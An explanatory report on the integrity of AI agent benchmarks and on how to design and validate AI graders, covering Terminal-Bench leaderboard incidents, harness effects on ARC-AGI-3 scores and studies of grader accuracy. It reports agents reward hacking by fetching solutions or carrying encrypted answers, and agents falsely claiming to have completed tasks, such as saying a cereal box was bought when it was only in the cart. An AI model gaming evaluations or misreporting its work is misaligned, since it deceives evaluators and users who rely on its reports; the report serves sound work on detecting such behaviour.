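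Terminal-Bench scores agents on command-line tasks. Its maintainers let developers run the benchmark themselves and send in the results. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent OB-1 that seemed to take first place. The maintainers then noticed that the company had given every task 30 minutes, although the limit for most was five minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on three.

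The maintainers removed the score but accepted that OpenBlock Labs had acted in good faith. The company soon resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 returned to first place. Without the new run, nobody could have known that the longer limits hadn't decided the ranking.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes more serious cases. OB-1 contained encrypted solutions to the tasks, and the company behind it publicly apologized after the maintainers removed it. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded the test files along with its agent, which it said was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, fetched solutions from the internet in several runs, and the maintainers rescored those runs to zero.

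None of these submitters had to alter the grader. They gained their advantage while running the agent, so grading the finished work on the evaluator's server would probably have passed the same runs. The maintainers now require full trajectories for all passing runs and have an AI grader search them for reward hacking. Submitters can challenge its findings.

Trajectories also let outsiders look for cheating. DebugML used its auditing tool, Meerkat, to find widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. Meerkat searches across many trajectories because some patterns don't show up in any single one.

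The graders that do this auditing need testing too. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, hosts a test set of 1,000 labeled trajectories. It contains 469 cases of cheating through the harness, 373 of reward hacking by the agent, and 154 clean runs. The set is useful for measuring how much cheating a grader catches, but less useful for estimating how often it would accuse honest submitters, who probably make up a much larger share of real entries.

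The maintainers also promised to publish their AI grader so that submitters can check their runs before uploading them. This is fair to honest developers, who can fix a mistake before losing their place over it. But it also lets a dishonest developer revise a submission until it passes, much as the students in Taiwan could.

By July 2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard listed 13 results that a member of the benchmark's own team had run and verified, according to Terminal-Bench.

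### Developers' own scores compared with independent ones

These incidents don't show that developers usually inflate their scores. Epoch AI compared developers' published results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most published scores were close to Epoch's, and systematic overestimation was rare. However, questions with fixed answers leave much less room for differences in setup than tasks that take an agent several hours.

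Rival researchers have also found mostly small differences. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a new family of language models, compares 18 published scores for competing models with results from its own reruns. The median difference was about two points, but two programming-test results differed by roughly 13, which the paper attributes to the way the original teams' scripts generated or processed the answers.

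A large gap can also have a harmless explanation. In April 2025, Epoch found that OpenAI's o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, well below the highest score OpenAI had claimed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI had published a lower score too, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

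Most published scores can't be compared with a second party's score for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several parties had reported, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of combinations. Among the 181 groups in which different organizations had reported on the same metric, 52% exceeded the threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and these figures don't show who reported the higher score, so they are evidence of disagreement but not of inflation.

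The same study found that developers document their tests less thoroughly than independent evaluators do. For 180 combinations with results from both, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Independent evaluators supplied only 16.6% of them.

Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were also empty for every agent result in the collection. A time limit like the one OpenBlock Labs changed would presumably be recorded in those fields, so a reader could not have spotted the change from the published record.

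Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports in 22 of them, and reran all the models under one setup in only eight. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. When developers copy a score, the reader can't tell whether a lead comes from the model or from differences in how each team ran the test.

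The available studies therefore support a fairly limited distrust of developers' own scores. A developer's score on fixed questions is probably close to what an independent evaluator would find. For an agent, a reader should ask for the harness, the limits and the number of attempts before relying on a small lead.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

Independent evaluation can also give the same model different scores. The ARC Prize foundation maintains ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a restricted set of these games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's scores as 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

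With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The rules of the games are fixed, so a lenient AI grader can't have caused the difference in scores.

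Both figures are also the best of six runs, one at each level of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, where the run without extra reasoning scored 34 points above the best Standard result. At the maximum effort level, the two scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. An evaluator that runs every test still has to choose which score to headline, though ARC Prize published all twelve results.

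OpenAI had already objected to the official harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported much better results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. There is a good case for including such features, since developers build them for use and a harness without them may underestimate the performance customers get. But comparing companies also requires common conditions, so ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness. It now reports both scores and labels each with its harness.

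The labels are easily lost. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites 99.9% in its opening. The technology news site TNW recounts in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that news coverage, including its own, widely compared this figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but it leaves more than a third of the benchmark unsolved.

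A developer's own harness doesn't always give its model the higher score. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's harness. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of Terminal-Bench, reports that switching from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the drop was mostly due to Terminus 2 being slower and running out of time.

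The machine that runs the test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that used the same model and harness but different limits on memory and other resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Anthropic's engineers began investigating because their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and they found that their own system was stopping tasks that briefly exceeded the memory limit. They advise readers to be skeptical of leads below three percentage points unless the configurations are documented and match.

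### What server-side grading does not fix

A server can consistently apply a wrong rubric or a faulty test. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their ranking hardly changed. The faulty version was therefore adequate for ranking these agents but not for estimating how many tasks they could do.

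Server-side grading does make such errors easier to correct if the evaluator keeps the runs. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers introduced version numbers that distinguish kinds of repair. If they change only the tests that check the work, they can regrade the stored runs, but if they change the tasks, time limits or machines, the agents have to run again. If submitters ran the grader, each of them would have to do the regrading.

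Running a biased grader on the evaluator's server does not remove its bias. If the grader scores answers from its own model family too highly, every entrant from that family gets the same advantage, and averaging several gradings only makes that advantage more stable.

Running the grader on the evaluator's server does not protect it from misleading text inside a submission. The essay that got 94 in all 20 gradings would presumably have got 94 from the teachers' copy too. Server-side grading would only have made the trick harder to find by trial and error, and a submitter who knows the model and the instructions can practice on a private copy. Server-side grading also gives no protection if the agent can reach the scoring code while it works.

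### What server-side grading costs

Cost is a minor obstacle to server-side grading of short texts. Grading every student's work five times, at 5 to 9 cents per grading, would have cost the Taiwan course about $257 to $463 per assignment. The free quota gave each student up to $7 to use over two weeks, or about $7,200 for the whole class. The arrangement the teachers chose could therefore have cost far more than server-side grading, but MediaTek paid for it.

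Running the agents is the expensive part of evaluating them. The twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $358,500 in total. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process and developers charge for.

Few independent evaluators can pay such bills alone. Terminal-Bench acknowledges grants for its leaderboard runs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute, so some of the companies whose models it ranks help pay for the ranking. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares the situation to that of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers they rated. The grants give evaluators a reason to avoid offending their funders, though they aren't evidence of biased results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that nonprofit auditors raise money from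 companies, governments and other donors so that they don't depend on any single funder. The auditors would run each model on both the company's harness and a standard one, and publish both scores.

An evaluator who takes over the grading also has to handle complaints, which takes up the time of someone qualified to settle them. More than half of the students in Taiwan found teacher-run grading unacceptable if they couldn't dispute the mark, even if they had free access to the grader. Chiang and colleagues recommend always publishing the criteria, which may prevent some complaints but also helps anyone who wants to manipulate the grader.

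One side usually has to reveal something to the other. A developer who wants an independent score at launch must give the evaluator access to an unreleased model. If the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's servers, the test tasks pass through those servers and stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep or use them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, which few companies would do.

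A cheaper compromise is to let submitters run their agents, require them to submit the full trajectories, grade those on the server, and rerun a random sample of tasks. The sample has to be fairly large. If 20 tasks are rerun and the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the rerun would probably expose a score inflated by 40 points but not one inflated by five.

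## What to show the grader and how to turn its verdict into a score

An evaluator who has the trajectories and runs the grader can still get inaccurate scores. The grader may lack the evidence it needs, the rubric may measure the wrong thing, or the software that parses the grader's reply may record an error as a score.

### Choosing the evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Cost and long runs |
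|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final answer | An incomplete or obviously wrong answer | Whether the agent did what it claims | Cheapest, and hardly affected by the length of the run |
| Full trajectory | Wrong values, skipped steps, claims that the record contradicts | Results that never appeared during the run | Grows with the run, and may exceed what the model can read |
| End state of the environment | Whether the goal was reached | How the agent got there | Almost free for a program, but someone has to write the check |
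| Tools for the grader | Facts missing from the record | Anything that has changed since the run | Several model calls per run |

These options can be combined, and the most expensive one isn't always necessary.

### Final answers and planted faults

A grader that sees only the request and the final answer can't detect a fault that leaves the answer unchanged. It may still appear to detect such faults, as Mohammadi showed by planting faults in runs known to be good.

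The runs came from a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script handled each case correctly by identifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund or passing the case on, and replying. Another program changed one step, for example by removing the eligibility check, and replayed the sequence in a fresh copy of the environment, so the later results were what the tools actually returned.

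Nobody has to label these runs, because automatic tests confirm that the script behind the original follows the written procedure in every case, and the program itself puts the fault in the altered copy. The program records the type of fault, the step where it occurs, whether the case still ended with the right refund or referral, and whether the reply changed. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs covering six types of fault and had graders judge them alongside 100 clean runs.

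Four of the six types, or 200 runs, left the reply exactly as it was. A small model, Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the request and the reply and flagged 34 to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. An evaluator might conclude that it catches about half of them. But the model received the same text for the correct originals and flagged those just as often. Mohammadi's measure exposes this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

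A grader that flags 76% of both faulty runs and clean runs scores 0. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so it scored 1.

The instruction mattered too. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell to 0.69. It still caught every skipped eligibility check and every unauthorized refund, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

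Seeing the steps didn't make the grader check the reply. In 50 runs, the reply ended with an invented promise in one of four wordings. The step-checking grader flagged one wording in all eight of its runs, but flagged the other three in only one of 42. It passed a reply that claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned one. Separately comparing the reply with the record of the run, as Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector does, seems a sensible addition, but Mohammadi didn't test this.

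The results come from small models in one simulated environment, and real faults can be harder to catch than planted ones. When Qwen2.5 14B was the agent in 60 cases, a program found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. The step-checking grader caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Planted faults are therefore better for exposing a useless grader than for predicting how many real faults a good one will catch.

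### Full trajectories

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI graders on web agents. Its dataset contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, and experts judged whether each run had succeeded. The main measure was precision, the share of the runs a grader passed that had really succeeded. No grader exceeded 70%, so at least three in ten of each grader's passes were wrong.

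The graders often accepted the agent's own account of its work. One agent, asked to open the product in the second row and second column, opened one in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A grader without screenshots agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the grader wrote that the agent had bought it. A trajectory that includes the agent's reasoning contains many small self-reports alongside the evidence, and a grader can confuse the two.

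Those graders used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested newer models on MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 Android runs. Two to four people labeled each run and discussed their disagreements. The study combined each of six grading methods with each of five models, and the 30 graders misclassified between 9% and 24% of runs. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 88.4% of runs, so some of the best graders' errors may be on ambiguous runs.

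The choice of evidence shown to the grader had a large effect. One method shows only the last screen, as an image and a text description, while a simple baseline shows all the actions and up to 48 screenshots.

| Model behind the grader | Accuracy with the last screen | Accuracy with actions and screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5% | 85.7% |
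| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 86.0% |

The two methods also use different instructions, so the evidence may not explain the whole gap, but the errors suggest that it matters. When GPT-5-mini saw only the last screen, it marked 38% of the successful runs as failures, and the proof of success often appears on an earlier screen. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points, or by 3.2 points if the grader also had text descriptions of the screens. It made no difference for Qwen. An evaluator who worries about misleading reasoning can therefore leave it out with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

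Models also differed in the errors they made. The study looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were good ones that the graders marked as failures. With Qwen, 71 of 78 were bad runs that the graders marked as successes. Often the agent in these runs had ignored a condition or finished only part of the task.

### Effects on leaderboards and training

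These errors can change a leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* ranked 24 agent-benchmark pairs by success rate, once with human labels and once with each grader. Replacing the human labels with a grader's moved a pair by up to 13 places.

A grader's accuracy alone doesn't predict how far off its success rates will be. Two of the graders that used Qwen were about 80% accurate. One had similar numbers of false positives and false negatives, which partly cancelled out, and its success rates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The other passed nearly all the good runs but also about 40% of the bad ones, and its success rates were off by an average of 17.3 points.

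The researchers also trained a small phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward.

| Source of the reward | Agreement with human labels | Trained agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| State check | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| AI grader with GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| AI grader with GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| AI grader with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate graders produced better agents, but the state check had an advantage because the researchers also used it to measure final success rates. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 passed fewer bad runs, which may explain why its agent did better. The evidence for this is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

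### Runs too long to read

The record of a long run may not fit into the grader's context window, the amount of text and images it can process at once. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with logs of research agents. Many of the logs repeated earlier messages at later steps, so the researchers removed the duplicates and kept the instructions and each new message.

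Showing the grader a summary is riskier. In one method that Lù and colleagues tested, a language model describes the changes from page to page, and the grader reads those descriptions. With Llama 3.3 70B, this method's precision was 52.5%, compared with 67.7% when the same model read the agent's steps and a text version of the final page. The methods also differ in how they reach a verdict, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap, but a summary can easily omit a detail that decides the grade, such as a wrong date.

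Leaving out screenshots is safer, at least in short runs. On MobileJudgeBench, a grader using GPT-5-mini was 89.6% accurate with at most eight evenly spaced screenshots, although most runs had more than eight. For about the same cost, 16 fairly sharp screenshots gave 91.2%, and 192 very small ones gave 86.6%. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the results are little evidence about agents that work for hours. For such runs, a grader would probably need to search the record for evidence on each criterion, as Zhuge and colleagues' agent did with project files.

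### End states

The end state of the environment is the best evidence when the task is to change something specific. A program can check that state without being influenced by anything the agent wrote, but the program's rules can be too strict. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of their five benchmarks had a precision of 83.8%, well above any AI grader, but failed 44% of the good runs. In one case, the user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the run failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

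On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the rules underestimated every agent and the AI grader overestimated every agent:

| Agent's model | Experts | AI grader (GPT-4o) | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The program and the AI grader both ranked Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher. Agreement between a program and an AI grader therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

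Many of these rules compare text. A check that inspects the state can do better, as the 94.6% agreement for the phone tasks suggests, but it can't show how the agent reached the result. In Mohammadi's test, 175 of the 300 planted faults left the right refund or referral in place, so a check of the end state would miss those 175.

Programs can catch some of these faults by checking the trajectory. Mohammadi's eight rules, such as requiring an eligibility check before a refund, caught every fault of four types without flagging a clean run, but caught none of the other two types. Adding a rule that required all the tools to be called in a set order caught all 50 faults of one of those two types, but also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. A rule should require only the order that matters, because agents can follow a sound procedure in more than one way.

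### Reference solutions

An evaluator can also show the grader a correct solution. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, giving GPT-4 a reference answer greatly reduced its grading errors. Reference solutions are harder to use for tasks that involve tools, because several sequences of actions can be correct.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,808 synthetic business workflows, each with a reference sequence of tool calls. Five models wrote their own sequences, and six AI graders marked the choice of tools, their arguments, their order, and how much of the request the sequences covered. A program marked the same four aspects by comparing each sequence with the reference. The researchers measured how closely the AI graders' marks matched the program's.

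The researchers also made the requests vaguer while keeping the references the same. On the vaguest requests, without seeing the reference, all six graders reached 77 to 82% of full agreement with the program, according to the study's summary. The full results range from 69 to 85%, depending on which model wrote the sequences. For any one model's sequences, the graders were within five points of each other, so a larger grader hardly helped. Combining all six hardly helped either.

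This ceiling of about 80% measures agreement with a program, not the share of runs that graders judge correctly, and the program makes mistakes. In a check of 120 workflows, a human annotator agreed with the program on 92.7% of marks overall but only 82.5% of marks for arguments, where the program penalized harmless extras. A vague request may also allow several sensible sequences, and no grader can tell from the request alone which one the reference contains. Part of the ceiling may therefore come from the questions, which would explain why stronger graders didn't exceed it.

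The instructions also contributed, because graders without a reference had been told to give full marks by default. When the default changed to half marks, agreement rose by at most one point on sequences from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points on those from the two weakest. A lenient default lowers agreement most when many of the runs are bad.

Seeing the reference helped some graders and hurt others. Averaged over all conditions, agreement fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these models relied too heavily on the order of the reference. In a test with one model's sequences, Gemini's agreement on medium and hard requests was the same with a reference from a different task as with the right one. An evaluator should therefore test a grader with and without a reference, and tell the grader which parts of the reference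 are mandatory.

### Graders with tools

If the record doesn't settle a question, a grader with tools can look for the answer. *Rubric Graders*, the documentation for an evaluation tool from the agent software company Letta, describes a grader that opens a web page to check what an agent reported about it. Access to the storage service would have helped the AI grader in the file-copy study.

Tools could also help with errors that more screenshots don't fix. On MobileJudgeBench, both GPT-5-mini and Qwen graders passed runs because the final screen looked right, without verifying the answer. The study suggests letting graders interact with the environment in such cases, but didn't test this.

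According to Letta, an ordinary AI grading takes half a second to two seconds, while a program takes less than a millisecond. At the prices the documentation lists for older models, 1,000 gradings cost between $0.15 and $2. A grader with tools costs more because it makes several model calls, and long trajectories raise the price further. It is reasonable to start with the record and use tools only for criteria the record doesn't settle.

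A grader that can click and type can also change the evidence, so it should have read-only access or work on a copy. If a price or seat availability has changed since the run, the grader may fail an agent that was right at the time. Saving the end state immediately after the run avoids this.

### One rubric or many criteria

An evaluator can ask for one overall score or for a separate verdict on each criterion. At RAND, a policy research organization, Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five methods in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026).

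| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | One model call with the task, the rubric and a description of each possible score |
| Metaprompting | A model rewrites the rubric before grading |
| List of items | A yes/no call for each required item, then a sum |
| Criteria decomposition | A model divides the rubric into smaller criteria, and software fits their weights to synthetic examples |
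| Prompt optimization | Software searches for instructions that reduce the error on synthetic examples |

The methods were tested on four datasets that experts had graded: school essays, answers to biology questions, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and logs of agents placing orders with a DNA supplier. The single rubric came closest to the experts' scores overall, and dividing it into smaller criteria consistently did worse. The list of items may help with small models or long lists, but it had no general advantage.

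The study reports that the single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. That reduction is weak evidence about rubric design, because the baselines also used single rubrics but ran on weaker or more specialized models. The comparison of the five methods on the same models is better evidence, but the researchers excluded reasoning models, partly because of their cost, and only one of the datasets consists of agent runs.

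A single rubric can still contain explicit criteria. Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that asked for a mark and a one-sentence reason for each of the four aspects, all in one reply. When Qwen3-32B graded sequences from Llama 3.3 70B, the structured prompt raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another grader and a weaker model's sequences, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 points on hard ones. A structured prompt therefore seems worth trying, but the 6.5-point gain doesn't hold in general.

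Separate graders have a clearer advantage in finding what went wrong. Jia and colleagues, mostly at the data company Snowflake, divided the job among several graders, each with its own question, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. In 59 runs where experts had marked 281 errors, these graders located 241, while a single baseline grader from an earlier benchmark located 138.

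Snowflake was testing its own system, and its graders had instructions and examples developed on similar runs, so the division of labor may not explain the whole difference. The totals count only errors that experts had marked, so they don't show how often the graders criticized sound steps, and several graders have more chances to make that mistake than one does.

Splitting a rubric also makes the final verdict depend on how the pieces are combined. Suppose a grader wrongly fails each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, independently of the others. If a run must pass every criterion, the chance that a perfect run passes is:

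- with four criteria, 0.95^4 ≈ 81%
- with ten criteria, 0.95^10 ≈ 60%

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* includes a method that asks a model to list the necessary sub-goals and then checks each one. With GPT-5-mini, 92% of the runs it passed were good, but it failed 36% of all the good runs. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, although the errors may have other causes.

Averaging the criteria avoids this strictness but can reward useless work. The hotel run would score 50% for the right hotel and a completed reservation, even though the traveler can't use the room as planned. For a task like this, every condition in the request should be mandatory, and the rubric should contain no others. Averages work better for essays and reports, which can be partly good.

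A grader usually needs only a few possible scores. Verma and colleagues' graders could give 0, 0.5 or 1, and at least 94% of the disagreements between them involved the 0.5. Jia and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3, and their graders often confused the two middle scores. A yes/no question avoids vague middle scores, but the grader also needs an option for inconclusive evidence. Without one, it has to guess, and the result depends on which answer its instructions make the default.

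### From a reply to a score

The grader's reply is text, and software has to extract the score from it. Letta's tool requests a structured reply with a number from 0 to 1 and a written reason. If the number is out of range, the tool replaces it with the nearest allowed value. If the grading fails, for example because the reply is unreadable or the model doesn't answer in time, the tool records a 0 with an error message. Both choices keep the evaluation running but can corrupt its results.

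Clamping would have turned the Taiwan essay's 94 out of 10 into a perfect 10. Suppose 48 essays each deserve and get a 7, and two others get a 94:

| Treatment of the two impossible marks | Reported average | What the evaluator notices |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10.5 out of 10 | The average is impossible |
| Clamp them to 10 | 7.1 | Nothing unusual |
| Reject and log them | 7.0 for 48 essays | Two gradings need investigation |

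Even leaving the marks alone would be safer than clamping, because the absurd average would reveal the fault. After clamping, nobody can tell the two marks from earned ones unless the software kept the original replies.

A grader can give an out-of-range score without being manipulated. If it should answer from 0 to 1 but mistakenly answers from 0 to 10, it might give poor work a 2 and good work a 9, and clamping would turn both into a perfect 1. Rejecting out-of-range marks would expose the mistake on the first run. A range check can't catch an undeserved top mark, however, because the top mark is within the range.

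Recording a failed grading as zero confuses a fault in the grader with a fault in the agent. If failures are random, the effect is easy to calculate:

reported average = true average × (1 − share of failed gradings)

An agent with a true average of 0.80 would get 0.72 if 10% of its gradings failed and were counted as zero. In one of Letta's examples, an agent must average at least 0.75 to pass, so this agent would be rejected because of unreadable replies or a slow connection.

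Leaving out the failed gradings solves the problem only if they are random. Long runs are more likely to exceed the context window or the time limit, and they may also be harder for the agent. Suppose an agent does 60 short tasks with 90% success and 40 long tasks with 50% success, and the grader fails on half of the long runs, whatever their outcome:

| Treatment of the 20 failed gradings | Reported success rate |
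|---|---|
| Grade them successfully on a second try | 74%, the true rate |
| Record them as zero | 64% |
| Leave them out | 80% |
| Give the lowest and highest possible rates | 64 to 84% |

The best solution is to repeat failed gradings, with the same maximum number of attempts for every agent. Only a technical failure should trigger a repeat, because regrading runs that got low marks would give agents extra chances at a higher mark, as the students in Taiwan had. If some gradings still fail, a person can grade those runs, or the evaluator can publish the range and the number of failures.

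### Setting up the grading

The following order puts the cheapest and most reliable checks first.

1. Write down every condition that the request sets, and no others.
2. Write a state check for each condition that the environment records. Try it on correct results in several forms, so that it doesn't fail a good answer over its wording.
3. Use a program for rules about the agent's actions that have a definite answer, such as whether an eligibility check came before a refund.
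4. Give the remaining criteria to an AI grader in one rubric. Show it the request, the actions and what the environment returned. Leave out the agent's reasoning or label it as a claim.
5. Have the grader mark each criterion as met, not met or not shown. For every criterion it marks as met, require the step number and an exact quotation from what the environment returned, or the number of a screenshot.
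6. Let a program confirm that each quotation appears in that step. This catches invented evidence and quotations of the agent's own claims, but a real quotation may still fail to support the verdict, so a person should read a sample.
7. If a criterion is not shown, let a grader with read-only tools look for the missing fact, or send the run to a person.
8. Check the final message separately against the record, since a grader that follows the steps may overlook an invented promise at the end.
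9. Compute the verdict in code from the individual results. Reject impossible values, repeat failed gradings, and keep every original reply.
10. Before using the scores, plant faults in a few known-good runs and grade both versions. If the grader flags a run with the wrong check-in date no more often than the correct original, change the evidence or the instructions before grading anything else.

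## Checking a grader against human labels and correcting its results

An evaluator needs human labels on a sample of real runs to measure how often a working grader is wrong about them. The evaluator can then use the same labels to correct the grader's pass rates. Planting faults exposes a grader that can't tell good runs from bad ones, but it doesn't measure that error rate.

### Collecting the labels

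A sound check of a grader has five steps:

1. Draw runs at random from those the grader will score, within groups that cover every agent and every level of difficulty.
2. Have at least three qualified people label each run independently. Give them the rubric and all the available evidence, even if the grader sees less, but hide the grader's verdicts and the agents' names.
3. Measure how often these people agree before they discuss any run.
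4. Settle on one consensus label for each run, usually the majority's.
5. Compare the grader with the consensus, and count its false positives and false negatives for each agent.

Random selection matters because people are bad at guessing where a grader will struggle. Cong and colleagues found that people and models had difficulty with different judgments, even when the comparison included only expert raters and the larger models. With that restriction, the rank correlation between people and models rose from 0.37 to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty. The models had most trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had most trouble judging coherence. The graders were small, so the mismatch may be weaker for strong graders of agent runs. Still, an evaluator who labels only the runs that look difficult to people will probably miss many of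 the grader's errors.

Purely random selection can waste effort when one verdict is rare. Suppose that a grader passed 800 of 1,000 runs, and that people label 100 of its passes and 100 of its failures. They find 10 bad runs among the passes and 20 good runs among the failures. Scaled up to all the runs, this gives:

| | Grader passed | Grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 720 | 40 |
| Bad runs | 80 | 160 |

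Sensitivity is 720 of 760, or 95%, and specificity is 160 of 240, or 67%. Calculating them directly from the 200 labels, without scaling up, would give 82% and 89% and make a lenient grader look strict.

The labelers shouldn't see the grader's verdicts because they may defer to them, as the annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study perhaps did. DeShong and colleagues plan to have experts grade without seeing the AI scores, but haven't done so yet.

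### Human agreement as the yardstick

When a criterion takes judgment, the only answer key is what qualified people conclude, so a realistic target is for the grader to agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. If two experts disagree on one item in six, a grader that disagrees with each of them on one item in six is doing about as well as a third expert would.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to agents that research questions of US law. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion in its rubric and its cited sources pass verification. Three attorneys and three candidate graders each scored 341 rubric items from 45 responses to 15 questions. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.644. The graders matched the attorneys' majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of the items, with kappas from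 0.708 to 0.726.

The comparison in which the graders appear to beat the attorneys favors the graders, because a majority of three is steadier than any one attorney and so easier to match. With three people and two possible verdicts, either all three pairs agree or only one pair does. An average agreement of 83.4% between pairs therefore means that the attorneys were unanimous on about 75% of the items, so the average attorney matched the majority on about 92%, more than any of the graders. That figure favors the attorneys, because each of them helped to form the majority. A fair test would compare the grader's agreement with each attorney to the attorneys' agreement with each other.

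Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are concrete. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI graders to check formulas that agents had proposed for scientific data. Five domain experts labeled a stratified sample of 135 items for each grading task. The graders' kappas with the expert majority were 0.82 for whether a formula respected scientific constraints, 0.84 for whether it recovered a hidden equation, and 0.77 for whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. All three fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. That is a lenient test, since a grader only has to reach the lowest agreement among the ten pairs of experts, but kappas this high would be good by most standards.

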